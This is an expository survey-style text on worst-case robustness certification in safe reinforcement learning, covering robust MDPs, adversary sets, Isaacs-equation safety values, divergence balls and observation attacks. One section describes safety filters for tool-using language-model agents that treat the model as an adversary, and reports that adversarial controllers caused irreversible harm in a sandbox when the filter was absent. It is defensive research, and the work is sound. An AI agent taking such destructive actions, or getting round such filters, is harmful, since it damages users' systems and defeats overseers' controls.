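# Worst-case robustness certification in safe reinforcement learning

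## What a worst-case guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward in problems where the agent must also perform reasonably or respect safety constraints, during training or after deployment. Worst-case robustness certification is a stricter project within that field, which aims to prove that an agent's reward or safety stays above a stated level under any disturbance of bounded size to its sensors, its motors or the world around it.

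Testing cannot supply such a proof, because the harmful disturbance may not be among those tested. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning than in, say, image classification, because an agent's actions help decide which situations it meets next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a violation, because small errors compound over a long run.

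### The model and the value of a policy

Suppose a delivery cart has to cross a hall with an open staircase along one side. The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here the cart's position and speed), a set of actions (steer, brake, accelerate), a reward for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. If the cart receives only camera images or other partial observations of its state, the model becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

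The value function gives the reward that a policy will obtain on average from a given state onward:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from s.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value. This is awkward for safety, because a fall down the stairs at step 500 with a penalty of 100 points lowers the value at the start by less than one point. The value function also satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The recursion reduces a question about a whole episode (one run from start to finish) to a question about one step, where a proof can insert an adversary's move.

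### Writing safety into the problem

A large penalty in the reward does not guarantee that the cart will stay off the stairs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even with a penalty of −100 for a collision, an agent may accept the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere. Suppose a fall has the same penalty, and a shortcut past the stairs gains 15 points but ends in a fall one time in ten. The expected penalty is 10 points, so an agent that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut.

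Constrained reinforcement learning therefore measures harm separately from reward. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximizes reward while keeping each expected total cost within its limit (*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, 2025). This guarantee is weak because it limits only the average cost. A limit of 1 on expected cost permits a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the hundredth. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that a constraint on the expectation neglects the tail of the distribution, where costs can be very large.

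A stricter formulation names a set of states that the agent must never enter. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as h(x_t) ≤ 0 at every time step t, where h is a function that is positive exactly in the unsafe region. A safety margin at one step therefore cannot offset a violation at another. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, add that the unsafe set has to be defined over the true state. The positions of two vehicles determine whether they have collided, but there is no sensible way to label an image as "collided". They also argue for keeping safety separate from reward, because attacks are rare and the car's efficiency matters little when one occurs.

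Certification can address either formulation. For never-enter constraints it needs a value function that measures a safety margin instead of a sum of rewards. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) defines such a safety value function, with h now positive where the system is safe, as

max over policies, min over disturbances, min over times, of h(state at that time).

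The innermost minimum picks out the worst moment of the run. Sign conventions vary between papers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses the opposite sign, so positive numbers mean violation.

### The adversary

An adversary is a mathematical model of whatever disturbs the system, which could be a person, wind, a worn wheel bearing or a badly calibrated camera. The adversary set contains all the disturbances that a guarantee allows for. It specifies what the disturbances can affect, what information they can depend on and how large a change they can make.

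Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, divide attacks mainly by what they alter. An attack on observations changes the cart's sensor readings but not its actual state, so it does harm only if it changes the action. An attack on the dynamics changes what happens next, regardless of what the agent believes. It may alter the action on its way to the motors (the policy outputs a steering angle of 10 degrees and the wheels turn 12), push the cart directly, or change the transition probabilities. The last case also covers uncertainty without an attacker, because engineers estimate transition probabilities from limited data. A robust MDP is an MDP in which they know only that the true probabilities lie in a given set.

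A white-box attacker has the policy's network and can compute which small change does the most damage, while a black-box attacker has to work from the agent's behavior. A certificate should assume a white-box attacker, because the guarantee should hold even if the network is not secret. The timing of the adversary's choices also matters, though it is easier to overlook. In an environment with randomness, an adversary that chooses at each step can do more harm than one that fixes every disturbance before the episode, even with the same allowed disturbances, because it can wait until the cart happens to drift toward the stairs and push then. A bound proved only for disturbances fixed in advance therefore does not automatically cover an adversary that chooses step by step.

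The perturbation budget limits the size of the changes, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single sensor reading, and the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The choice of norm matters a good deal for images. On an image of 10,000 pixels, an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows a change whose ℓ₂ length is 100ε.

The budget may apply to each step (written ε here) or to the whole episode (written B). Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik limit each step, whereas Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, limit the norm of the entire sequence of changes. In a 100-step episode, changes of ℓ₂ norm 0.1 at every step form a sequence of norm 1, so a certificate for B = 1 covers everything that ε = 0.1 allows. It also covers a single change of size 1 at the worst moment, which ε = 0.1 forbids.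 Robustness "at 0.1" can therefore refer to very different attackers in different papers.

Choosing the size of the set requires judgment, because real disturbances fall outside a set that is too small, while a set that is too large makes the agent prepare for unrealistic conditions. Schott and colleagues note that with an extremely large set, the best policy is to choose every action with equal probability.

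### The form of a certificate

Write V(π, ν) for the value that policy π obtains against adversary ν. The worst-case value of π is the lowest V(π, ν) that any member of the adversary set can force. A certificate is a proved lower bound on it:

for every ν in the adversary set, V(π, ν) ≥ L.

A valid L is not necessarily useful. If rewards are never negative, L = 0 is a correct certificate for every policy. Even a high L means little until the reader knows four more things.

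- The system model: which transition probabilities, equations of motion or simulator the proof assumes.
- The adversary set: what the adversary touches, when it chooses, and its norm and budget. A disturbance slightly over budget is outside the guarantee.
- The quantity bounded, and over how many steps.
- The confidence level, if the bound comes from random samples.

The quantity being certified causes the most confusion. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates a certificate for an action from a certificate for reward. The action certificate gives a radius within which no change to the observation alters the agent's choice at that step. It does not show that the choice was good or add up the consequences over an episode. For reward, the paper distinguishes bounds on the expectation, a percentile and the absolute total.

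For their never-enter constraint, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik instead fix the requirement and look for the largest per-step ε at which no adversary can break it. Computing that number exactly is usually infeasible, so their algorithm returns a smaller one. A method is sound if the number it returns never exceeds the true limit, and complete in their sense if the number is also within a stated distance of that limit. An unsound method gives no guarantee, while a sound but incomplete method gives a valid one but may understate the limit by more than the stated distance.

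Expected reward under the worst adversary is still an average over trajectories, so a bound on it does not bound the worst single trajectory. Suppose the cart earns 100 for reaching the far door and 0 for a fall. A certificate of 35 on expected reward guarantees that the cart arrives in at least 35 percent of episodes, but it may fall in the other 65 percent. Bounding the worst trajectory requires assuming that every random event has its worst possible outcome. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which one policy earns 311 + 2γ on average but only 44 + 2γ on its worst trajectory, while another earns 310 + 2γ both on average and at worst. Few people would hesitate to choose the second policy, but in other problems the worst-trajectory criterion lets an extremely rare event determine the choice.

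Li and colleagues bound an exponential utility that penalizes variable returns. In the risk-averse setting, this utility lies between the worst-case and the expected reward, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the expected reward.

Li and colleagues estimate their bound from sampled episodes and allow a 1 percent chance that it is invalid. If they repeated the certification procedure many times, at most about one run in a hundred would return an invalid bound. The 1 percent is not the probability that an attack succeeds in a given episode. Anyone who certifies a hundred policies this way and publishes only the best result can no longer claim 99 percent confidence, because the best result is more likely than the others to come from a misleading sample.

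### Bounds from below and from above

An attack gives an upper bound on a policy's worst-case reward. Suppose a policy earns 100 when undisturbed, and the strongest known attack by a permitted adversary reduces that to 60. The worst-case reward is then at most 60, and it may be lower because a worse adversary may exist. If a certificate proves that no permitted adversary can reduce the reward below 35, the worst case is between 35 and 60.

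```
0                 35          60                  100
|-----------------|===========|-------------------|
                  certificate best attack         no attack
```

The true worst case lies on the double line, between 35 and 60. The gap of 25 may come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone. Better attacks lower the 60, and tighter proofs raise the 35. The two numbers are comparable only if they are for the same policy, model, adversary set and quantity. An attack that scores 30 against a certificate of 35 is a sign that one of these differs, that someone made a mistake, or that sampling error has distorted one of the numbers.

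All of this evaluates one fixed policy. Finding the best policy is another problem, and its answer is the minimax value, the best worst-case value that any policy can secure:

max over π, min over ν, of V(π, ν).

A certificate that proves a floor of 35 for a policy also proves that the minimax value is at least 35. The attack that brought one policy down to 60 does not put an upper bound on the minimax value, because a better policy might achieve 80 against every adversary in the set.

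### Kinds of evidence

A proof about a model can cover infinitely many disturbances and, in the best case, an unlimited time. It holds with certainty for the model's equations, but mathematics alone cannot establish whether the real cart obeys them.

A computed network bound applies to the actual trained network. An algorithm propagates a region of possible inputs through the layers and returns limits that the outputs cannot cross. In principle, these limits rule out every bad action within the region, but they may be too loose to be useful. Most such tools analyze one decision at a time, so bounding the reward of an episode again requires a model of each action's effects.

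Statistical bounds use sampling instead of exhaustive analysis. The best-known technique, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the agent's observations, and its certificate applies only to the resulting noisy policy. A statistical bound can hold for every adversary in the set, but with a stated level of confidence rather than certainty.

One simulated attack that succeeds within the budget is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence for robustness, because the search may have missed a harmful disturbance.

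Robot trials are the only evidence here that involves the physical machine, with its friction, delays and dirt. If 300 independent runs under the same conditions produce no failure, the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This result reflects only the disturbances that occurred, which may not have included a worst case. A failure is often more informative. If the disturbance that caused it was inside the certified set, the model or the proof is wrong. Otherwise, the set was too small for the robot's working environment.

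## Proofs for systems whose state is fully observed

Proofs are easiest when the controller always has the exact state, such as a cart's position and speed, and only the results of its actions are uncertain. The worst-case value then satisfies an exact equation, which a computer can solve if the model is small. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the model is a robust MDP. If the uncertainty is a bounded disturbance to a system with known equations of motion, the equation is the Isaacs equation from differential game theory, and its solution is the safety value function.

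### The robust Bellman equation

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that the best policy may be very sensitive to errors in the estimated transition probabilities. In a robust MDP, each state s and action a therefore has a set 𝒫(s, a) of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one:

V(s) = max over a, min over p in 𝒫(s, a), of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

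The robust Bellman equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with an adversary's move added after the agent's. Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming* that its solution is the minimax value if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice of next-state distribution for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other.

The worst case over an episode is a minimum over the adversary's first choice and all its later choices. The proof needs rectangularity, which makes these choices independent, at the step where it moves the later minimum inside the expectation over the next state. There, the minimum is the worst-case value of that state. If the choices are linked, the most harmful choice now may rule out the most harmful choice later, and the value of a state depends on how the cart got there.

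To solve the equation, we start with any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction. Suppose two guesses U and V differ by at most 1 in every state. For any state and action, let p be the worst distribution against V. The adversary could also use p against U, where it would yield at most γ more. So the worst case against U is at most γ above the worst case against V, and the reverse holds by the same argument. Taking the best action cannot widen the gap, because if every number in a list changes by at most γ, so does the largest. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and an initial error of 100, 88 rounds bring the error below 0.01.

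This argument does not use rectangularity, so the iteration converges even when the real uncertainty is linked across states. In that case, however, the result may be lower than the true worst case.

For certification we fix the policy and drop the maximum over actions. Iyengar shows that if a function W satisfies

W(s) ≤ Σ p(s′) [ r + γW(s′) ] for every state s and every p in the set,

then W is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value. This is convenient, because nobody has to trust the program that produced W. A separate and much simpler program can check the inequality state by state.

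Robust value iteration takes moderately more computing time than ordinary value iteration. In Iyengar's experiments on random problems, both needed about 154 rounds, but the robust version took nearly twice as long with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000 states (650 seconds against 136). Iyengar calls these results preliminary, and the code was not optimized. In a separate test on stopping problems, robust policies earned about 15 percent less than ordinary ones on the estimated model but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar attributes this to the two policies differing in only a few critical states.

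### A fixed or a changing adversary

A rectangular adversary may pick a new distribution every time the cart returns to a state. This seems to give the adversary too much freedom if the real probabilities are unknown but constant. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, whereas the effect of wind changes during the flight.

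Iyengar proved that the two adversaries force the same value on any stationary policy, which is one that applies the same rule at every time step. When the cart returns to a state under such a policy, the adversary faces the same problem as before, so the choice that was worst for the policy then is still worst, and the adversary gains nothing by changing it.

The result does not extend to an agent with memory. Such an agent could learn from experience which distribution the fixed adversary picked and adapt to it, and Iyengar notes that stationary policies are then no longer the best response. The robust value is still a lower bound on what the best adaptive agent can achieve, but it may be pessimistic.

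"Fixed" here means that the adversary fixes a distribution for each state and action. The harm it does still depends on where the cart is, unlike the harm from a schedule of pushes written before the episode. Bovy and colleagues show that the equivalence also fails in robust POMDPs, where the agent cannot see the state.

### When the uncertainty is linked

The rectangularity assumption is often false. Suppose the cart must cross a patch of gravel and then a patch of wet tiles, and its tire pressure is unknown. Soft tires help on gravel and hurt on tiles. The cart therefore crosses the gravel with probability p and the tiles with probability 1 − p, where p is between 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of crossing both is p(1 − p), which is never below 0.09. A rectangular adversary can give the cart hard tires on the gravel and soft tires on the tiles, which lowers the bound on crossing both to 0.1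 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The 0.01 certificate is correct because allowing impossible combinations only enlarges the adversary set. But it is nine times too low, and the gap grows with each additional patch that depends on the same tires.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that computing the exact worst-case value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for arbitrary sets of possible transition probabilities, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large models. The best policy may also have to randomize and remember the past. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, showed that finding the best policy is hard even with only two candidate sets of transition probabilities, if the policy may use neither randomness nor memory. For policies that may randomize, Li constructs problems where a local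 search can get stuck at a policy that is not the best.

In Li's case, with two candidate models, one can certify a given policy by evaluating it under both and taking the lower value, but finding the best policy is intractable.

S-rectangularity is a useful middle ground in which the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may be linked. For example, each floor section might have one unknown grip coefficient that affects both braking and steering. The best policy may then be randomized, because the adversary must choose the coefficient before it knows which action will be drawn. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) conclude in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that s-rectangular models are the only ones that are tractable in full generality, although many others are tractable in a weaker sense.

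### The inner minimum over an L1 ball

Each round of the iteration has to find the worst distribution in 𝒫(s, a) for every state and action. How difficult this is depends on the shape of the set. A common choice is the L1 ball, which contains every distribution p whose total difference from a nominal distribution p₀ is at most a radius ρ:

Σ | p(s′) − p₀(s′) | ≤ ρ.

Suppose an action leads to a next state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.1. Ignoring the immediate reward and discounting, its nominal value is 9. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary can move 0.1 of probability from the good state to the bad one, because the change counts at both states. The probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, and the value falls to 8. If another action leads for certain to a state worth 8.5, an ordinary agent still chooses the first action, but a robust agent chooses the second.

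With more next states, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the next states by value.
2. Take probability from the most valuable state until it is empty, then from the second most valuable, and so on, up to a total of ρ/2.
3. Give all of it to the least valuable state.

If the values are 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.2, the nominal value is 5. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary moves all 0.05 from the first state and 0.05 from the second to the third. The probabilities become 0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the value falls to 4.2.

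Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove the reverse of this rule, for an adversary that maximizes a risk. Any distribution in the ball moves some amount of probability from certain states to others. For a given amount, the most harmful choice is to remove it where the value is highest and add it where the value is lowest, and moving more never helps the agent. Sorting the k next states takes most of the time, so the running time grows only as k log k.

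The adversary shifts probability to the least valuable state, even if that state's nominal probability is zero. If the uncertainty set allows every state in the model, the adversary can move a cart from the middle of the hall to the bottom of the stairs in one step. Engineers can prevent this by listing which next states are physically possible, but the certificate then depends on that list being correct.

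### KL balls and outcomes the model rules out

Another way to measure the distance from the nominal distribution is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖p₀) = Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p₀(s′) ).

A KL ball contains the distributions for which this is at most δ. To find the worst one, we charge the adversary a price λ per unit of divergence and minimize Σ p(s′)V(s′) + λ(KL(p‖p₀) − δ). The minimizer multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescales so that the sum is 1, which shifts probability smoothly toward low values. Substituting it back gives the dual form:

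worst-case value = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log Σ p₀(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λδ }.

This search is over one number, λ, however many next states there are. Every λ gives a valid lower bound, so an imprecise search makes the certificate looser but still valid. Nilim and El Ghaoui state in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003) that the robust algorithm for KL bounds has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

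In the example with values 10 and 0, a KL ball with δ = 0.044 gives the same worst case of 8 as the L1 ball, at λ of about 12.3. The two sets differ when the bad outcome is rare. If its nominal probability is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the L1 ball with ρ = 0.2 still lets the adversary raise it by 0.1, to 0.101, while the same KL ball limits it to about 0.021.

When δ is large enough, the dual form reduces to the lowest value among the next states to which the model gives a positive probability (the support). A distribution that puts all its probability on the worst of these states has divergence log(1/p₀), where p₀ is that state's nominal probability, so the adversary can choose that state with certainty once δ reaches this number. For a nominal probability of 0.1 this happens at δ = 2.3, and for 0.001 at 6.9. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement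 Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, point out that if δ is at least log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability anywhere in the model, the whole problem becomes one of maximizing reward on the worst possible path.

However large δ is, the ball excludes any outcome with nominal probability zero, because the logarithm would be infinite, and this is a serious weakness for safety. Iyengar proposes choosing δ so that the ball is a 95 percent confidence region around the estimated probabilities, using a statistical approximation that is accurate for large samples. With two possible next states and 43 observations, this gives δ of about 0.045. But if the true probability of a fall is 1 percent, there is a 65 percent chance that 43 observations include no fall. The estimate is then zero and the ball excludes falls, so the supposed 95 percent certificate is wrong at least 65 percent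 of the time. An L1 ball avoids this problem as long as falls are on the list of possible outcomes, because it can include outcomes with nominal probability zero.

### Worst-case costs

A robust constrained MDP adds a limit on expected cost. The agent maximizes its worst-case reward while its worst-case cost stays below b:

max over π of min over P of V_r(π, P), subject to max over P of V_c(π, P) ≤ b.

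When the model is known exactly, the usual method is Lagrangian. It replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost, which gives an ordinary MDP, and adjusts λ until the policy meets the cost limit. This is harder when the model is uncertain, because the model that is worst for reward may not be the one that is worst for cost.

Suppose the floor is either sticky or slippery. On a sticky floor, the cart is slow and gets a reward of 6 at an expected cost of 1. On a slippery floor, it gets a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 3. Its worst-case reward is 6 and its worst-case cost is 3, so with λ = 2 the correct combined number is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. A robust MDP with reward r − 2c must use the same floor for both terms, which gives 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 on the sticky floor and 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 on the slippery one. The result is 4, which is dangerous for a certificate because it overstates the worst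 case.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) takes a different route. The epigraph form of a problem turns the objective into one more constraint. Here that means picking a target L and asking whether some policy has a worst-case reward of at least L and a worst-case cost of at most b. To answer this, we minimize over policies the larger of the two shortfalls,

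max{ L − min over P of V_r(π, P), max over P of V_c(π, P) − b }.

If the result is zero or less, the target is achievable and we can raise L. Otherwise we lower it. The method evaluates each shortfall under its own worst model and never adds the shortfalls together.

Certifying an existing policy is easier than searching for one, because the conflict between the worst-case models for reward and cost matters only during the search. Two separate robust evaluations, one for reward and one for cost, are enough. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, each evaluation amounts to solving a robust Bellman equation.

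### The Isaacs equation

An expected cost below b still allows the occasional fall. For a requirement that the cart never fall, we need the safety value function. Let g(x) be the distance to failure in state x, positive where the cart is safe, and let f(x, u, d) be the next state after control u and disturbance d. The score of a run, the minimum of g(x_t) over all times t ≥ 0, splits into two parts:

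min{ g(x₀), minimum of g(x_t) over t ≥ 1 }.

The first part is settled before anyone moves. The second is the original problem again, starting from x₁ = f(x₀, u, d). If the controller picks u for the best and the disturbance then picks d for the worst, the value must satisfy

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

This is the discrete-time Isaacs equation. It contains no probabilities or averages, so a positive value is a guarantee for every run the disturbance can produce.

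The order of the max and the min determines who moves first. Here the controller chooses u first, and the disturbance d can depend on it. Suppose the next state's margin is u × d, where both can be −1 or +1. The disturbance can always make the margin −1 if it moves second, whereas the controller can always make it +1 if the disturbance moves first. Moving second never puts the disturbance at a disadvantage, so a certificate computed in this order also holds for a disturbance that cannot depend on u. The continuous-time theory, known as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, uses the same convention. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lets the disturbance depend on current and past control, but not on future control.

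The safe set consists of all states with V(x) > 0, and a cart that starts in it can stay in it. By the equation, V(x) is at most the max-min term, so there is a control that keeps the next state's value at or above V(x), whatever the disturbance. If the cart applies such a control at every step, the value never falls below its starting value. Since g is never smaller than V, the distance to failure stays positive forever.

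Unlike the robust Bellman equation, this equation has no discount factor, so it is not a contraction and can have many solutions. For example, any constant below the minimum of g satisfies it. The true value is the largest solution, which the standard method finds by starting with V = g and iterating downward. The result after k rounds proves only that the cart can stay safe for k steps, so stopping early gives an overoptimistic answer about the long run.

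Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, studied starting the iteration from another function, such as the solution for a slightly different mass or wind. They prove that the converged result may understate the safe set but never overstates it. This is consistent with the proof above, which works for any solution of the equation, not just the largest. In their examples, this warm start was 1.6 times faster than the standard method and 6.2 times faster than a version with an untuned discount factor. Discounting makes the iteration a contraction, but it can converge slowly.

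### Braking before the stairs

Suppose the cart drives straight toward the stairs at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If a disturbance, such as a slope or a wet floor, can cancel up to D m/s² of the braking, the safety value at distance z and speed v is

V(z, v) = z − v² / (2(5 − D)).

This is the distance left to the edge once the cart has stopped in the worst case.

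| Braking the disturbance can cancel | Distance needed from 10 m/s | Value at 14 m from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 10 m | +4 m |
| 1 m/s² | 12.5 m | +1.5 m |
| 2 m/s² | 16.7 m | −2.7 m |

The state with the cart 14 m away and moving at 10 m/s is in the safe set for D = 1 but not for D = 2. The first 1 m/s² of disturbance adds 2.5 m to the stopping distance, and the second adds 4.2 m. At D = 4.5, the cart would need 100 m to stop. An error in the assumed disturbance therefore matters most when the controller has little spare control authority.

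The formula also assumes that the cart knows its speed and reacts at once. A delay of 0.1 seconds uses up another meter.

Few systems have a formula like this. The general method puts a grid over the state space and updates the value at each grid point. With 100 points per dimension, the cart's two state variables need 10,000 values. Six variables need a trillion, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and ten need 10²⁰. Ganai and colleagues report that grid methods have been used in practice on systems with at most six dimensions, and that methods for larger systems rely on special structure, such as parts that can be solved separately. Even a small grid has numerical errors between its points, which a strict proof would have to bound. Neural networks can approximate the safety value in far more dimensions, but the approximation alone does not prove that a system is safe.

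### How much data robust values need

So far the nominal probabilities were simply given. If they come from samples, the question is how many samples an algorithm needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within α of the best. For ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator that can generate a next state from any state and action, the answer is of the order of

|S| |A| / ((1 − γ)³ α²),

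where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. One might expect robustness to make this uniformly worse, but it depends on the set. Wang and colleagues prove new bounds for KL sets and collect the best earlier ones for others. The table compares them with ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving out constants and logarithms. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so δ = 0.1 corresponds to ρ = 0.2. The χ² divergence is another measure of distance, which weights squared differences by 1/p₀.

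| Adversary set | Data needed, relative to ordinary learning | At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | min{1, (1 − γ)/δ} | 0.1 |
| χ² | between 1 + δ/(1 − γ) and 1 + max{δ, √δ}/(1 − γ) | 11 to 33 |
| KL | at least max{1, δe^δ/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/p_min} | at least 11 |

The same δ means different things in different rows, so the table does not compare adversaries of equal strength. It does show that a robust value can be easier to learn than an ordinary one.

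In the KL row, rare transitions can greatly increase the data needed, because the last term grows as the smallest transition probability, p_min, shrinks. With δ = 0.5 and p_min at one in a million, the lower bound is about 2,500 times the data needed for ordinary learning. If δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, robustness requires no extra data. Once δ passes the collapse point at log(1/p_min), the requirement becomes |S||A|/p_min and no longer depends on the accuracy α, because the learner only has to find out which next states are possible, not how likely they are.

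The results above assume a simulator, whereas *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) studies an agent that learns only by acting in the nominal environment. The paper bounds the agent's robust regret, which is the sum over episodes of the gap between the best worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy the agent used. The regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average gap shrinks toward zero. The bound depends on a measure of how complicated the robust value functions are, not on the number of states or actions.

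Their result requires that every transition available to the adversary also be possible in the nominal environment. KL and χ² sets satisfy this automatically. Total-variation sets need an extra assumption. Without it, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially, because the worst case may pass through states the agent never visits in training. Excluding unseen outcomes makes learning feasible, but the certificate then doesn't cover accidents nobody has observed, which is why KL sets looked unsafe above.

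These results also differ from a certificate based on data because δ describes a real gap between the simulator and the world, which more samples do not shrink. The radius of a confidence set covers only sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate. Wiesemann and colleagues build a confidence set that contains the true probabilities with confidence 1 − β, so the worst-case value over the set is a valid lower bound on the true value with at least the same confidence.

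### Safety certificates from logs

Baheri and Wei apply this idea to reachability. Their system is a software agent built on a language model, which acts by calling tools, some of which (deleting files, for instance) cannot be undone. They describe the situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "holds write permission", so that the agent and its environment become a small MDP. They then bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state within T steps. Because the value is now a risk, the worst case is a maximum:

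V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over p in 𝒫(s, a), of Σ p(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

with V = 1 in unsafe states. The first maximum treats the language model itself as an adversary. The certificate therefore covers any model that uses only permitted actions, and the operator can replace the model without computing a new one. A safety filter blocks all other actions, and halting is always permitted.

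The sets are L1 balls around the frequencies in the logs. For n observations of an action with k possible outcomes, R state-action pairs in total and a failure probability of η, the radius is

ρ = √( (2/n) · log( (2^k − 2) R / η ) ).

With two outcomes, 200 pairs and η = 0.05, a radius of 0.2 requires about 450 observations of each pair. Earlier outcomes influence which actions appear in the log, so the number of observations is random. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n before looking at the data and discard any surplus. If a pair has too few observations, they let the adversary choose any outcome from a list of possible ones.

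On a grid world with known probabilities, a filter built from 12,000 logged episodes had a certified risk of 0.072, eight times the true worst-case risk of 0.009. The filter forbade half of all state-action pairs. With 120,000 episodes, the certified risk for the same filter fell to 0.023. The bound held in all 100 repetitions at each of the two data sizes.

In a more telling test, which used a file-system sandbox, the logs contained no harmful sequence. A method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact certified zero risk, and an adversarial controller then caused harm in every run. The robust filter blocked the untried actions that could lead to harm, and the same adversary caused no harm. With this filter, seven controllers, six of them based on small open-weights language models, produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. Without it, the worst controller was unsafe in 84.7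 percent of episodes.

The certificate depends on two assumptions that cannot be proved from the logs. The list of possible outcomes must be complete, and the yes-or-no facts must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei calculate that if the second assumption fails and history can shift the next-state probabilities by some L1 distance, the risk bound rises by up to T/2 times that distance. In the sandbox, T was 10 and the risk limit was 0.05, so a shift of 0.01 could raise the bound by as much as the entire limit. Their statistical test measured a distance of 0.08, but chance alone could produce a distance of up to 0.20. The test therefore found no evidence of a violation, but it was far too coarse to rule out a shift of 0.01.

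## Proofs for agents that cannot see the true state

So far we have assumed that the cart's sensors give its exact position. If the sensors can be wrong, we can still compute the worst-case value of a given policy, often with little extra work, but finding the best policy becomes much harder. There may be no policy that is best in every state, and for some questions about the best policy, no algorithm can always find the answer.

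### An adversary that corrupts observations

Suppose a car plans its route from GPS coordinates that may be off by two meters. Next to a wall, such an error can make the car steer into the wall, although nothing has disturbed the car itself. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) models this as a state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP plus, for each true state s, a set B(s) of states that the adversary may show the agent. For the car, B(s) would be all positions within two meters of s.

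The adversary is a function ν that picks one state ν(s) from B(s). The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on the true s. The worst-case value of a fixed policy then satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s), of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that the right-hand side is a contraction, so we can solve the equation in the same way as the robust Bellman equation. Their algorithm goes through the states one at a time, tries every ŝ in B(s) and keeps the lowest result.

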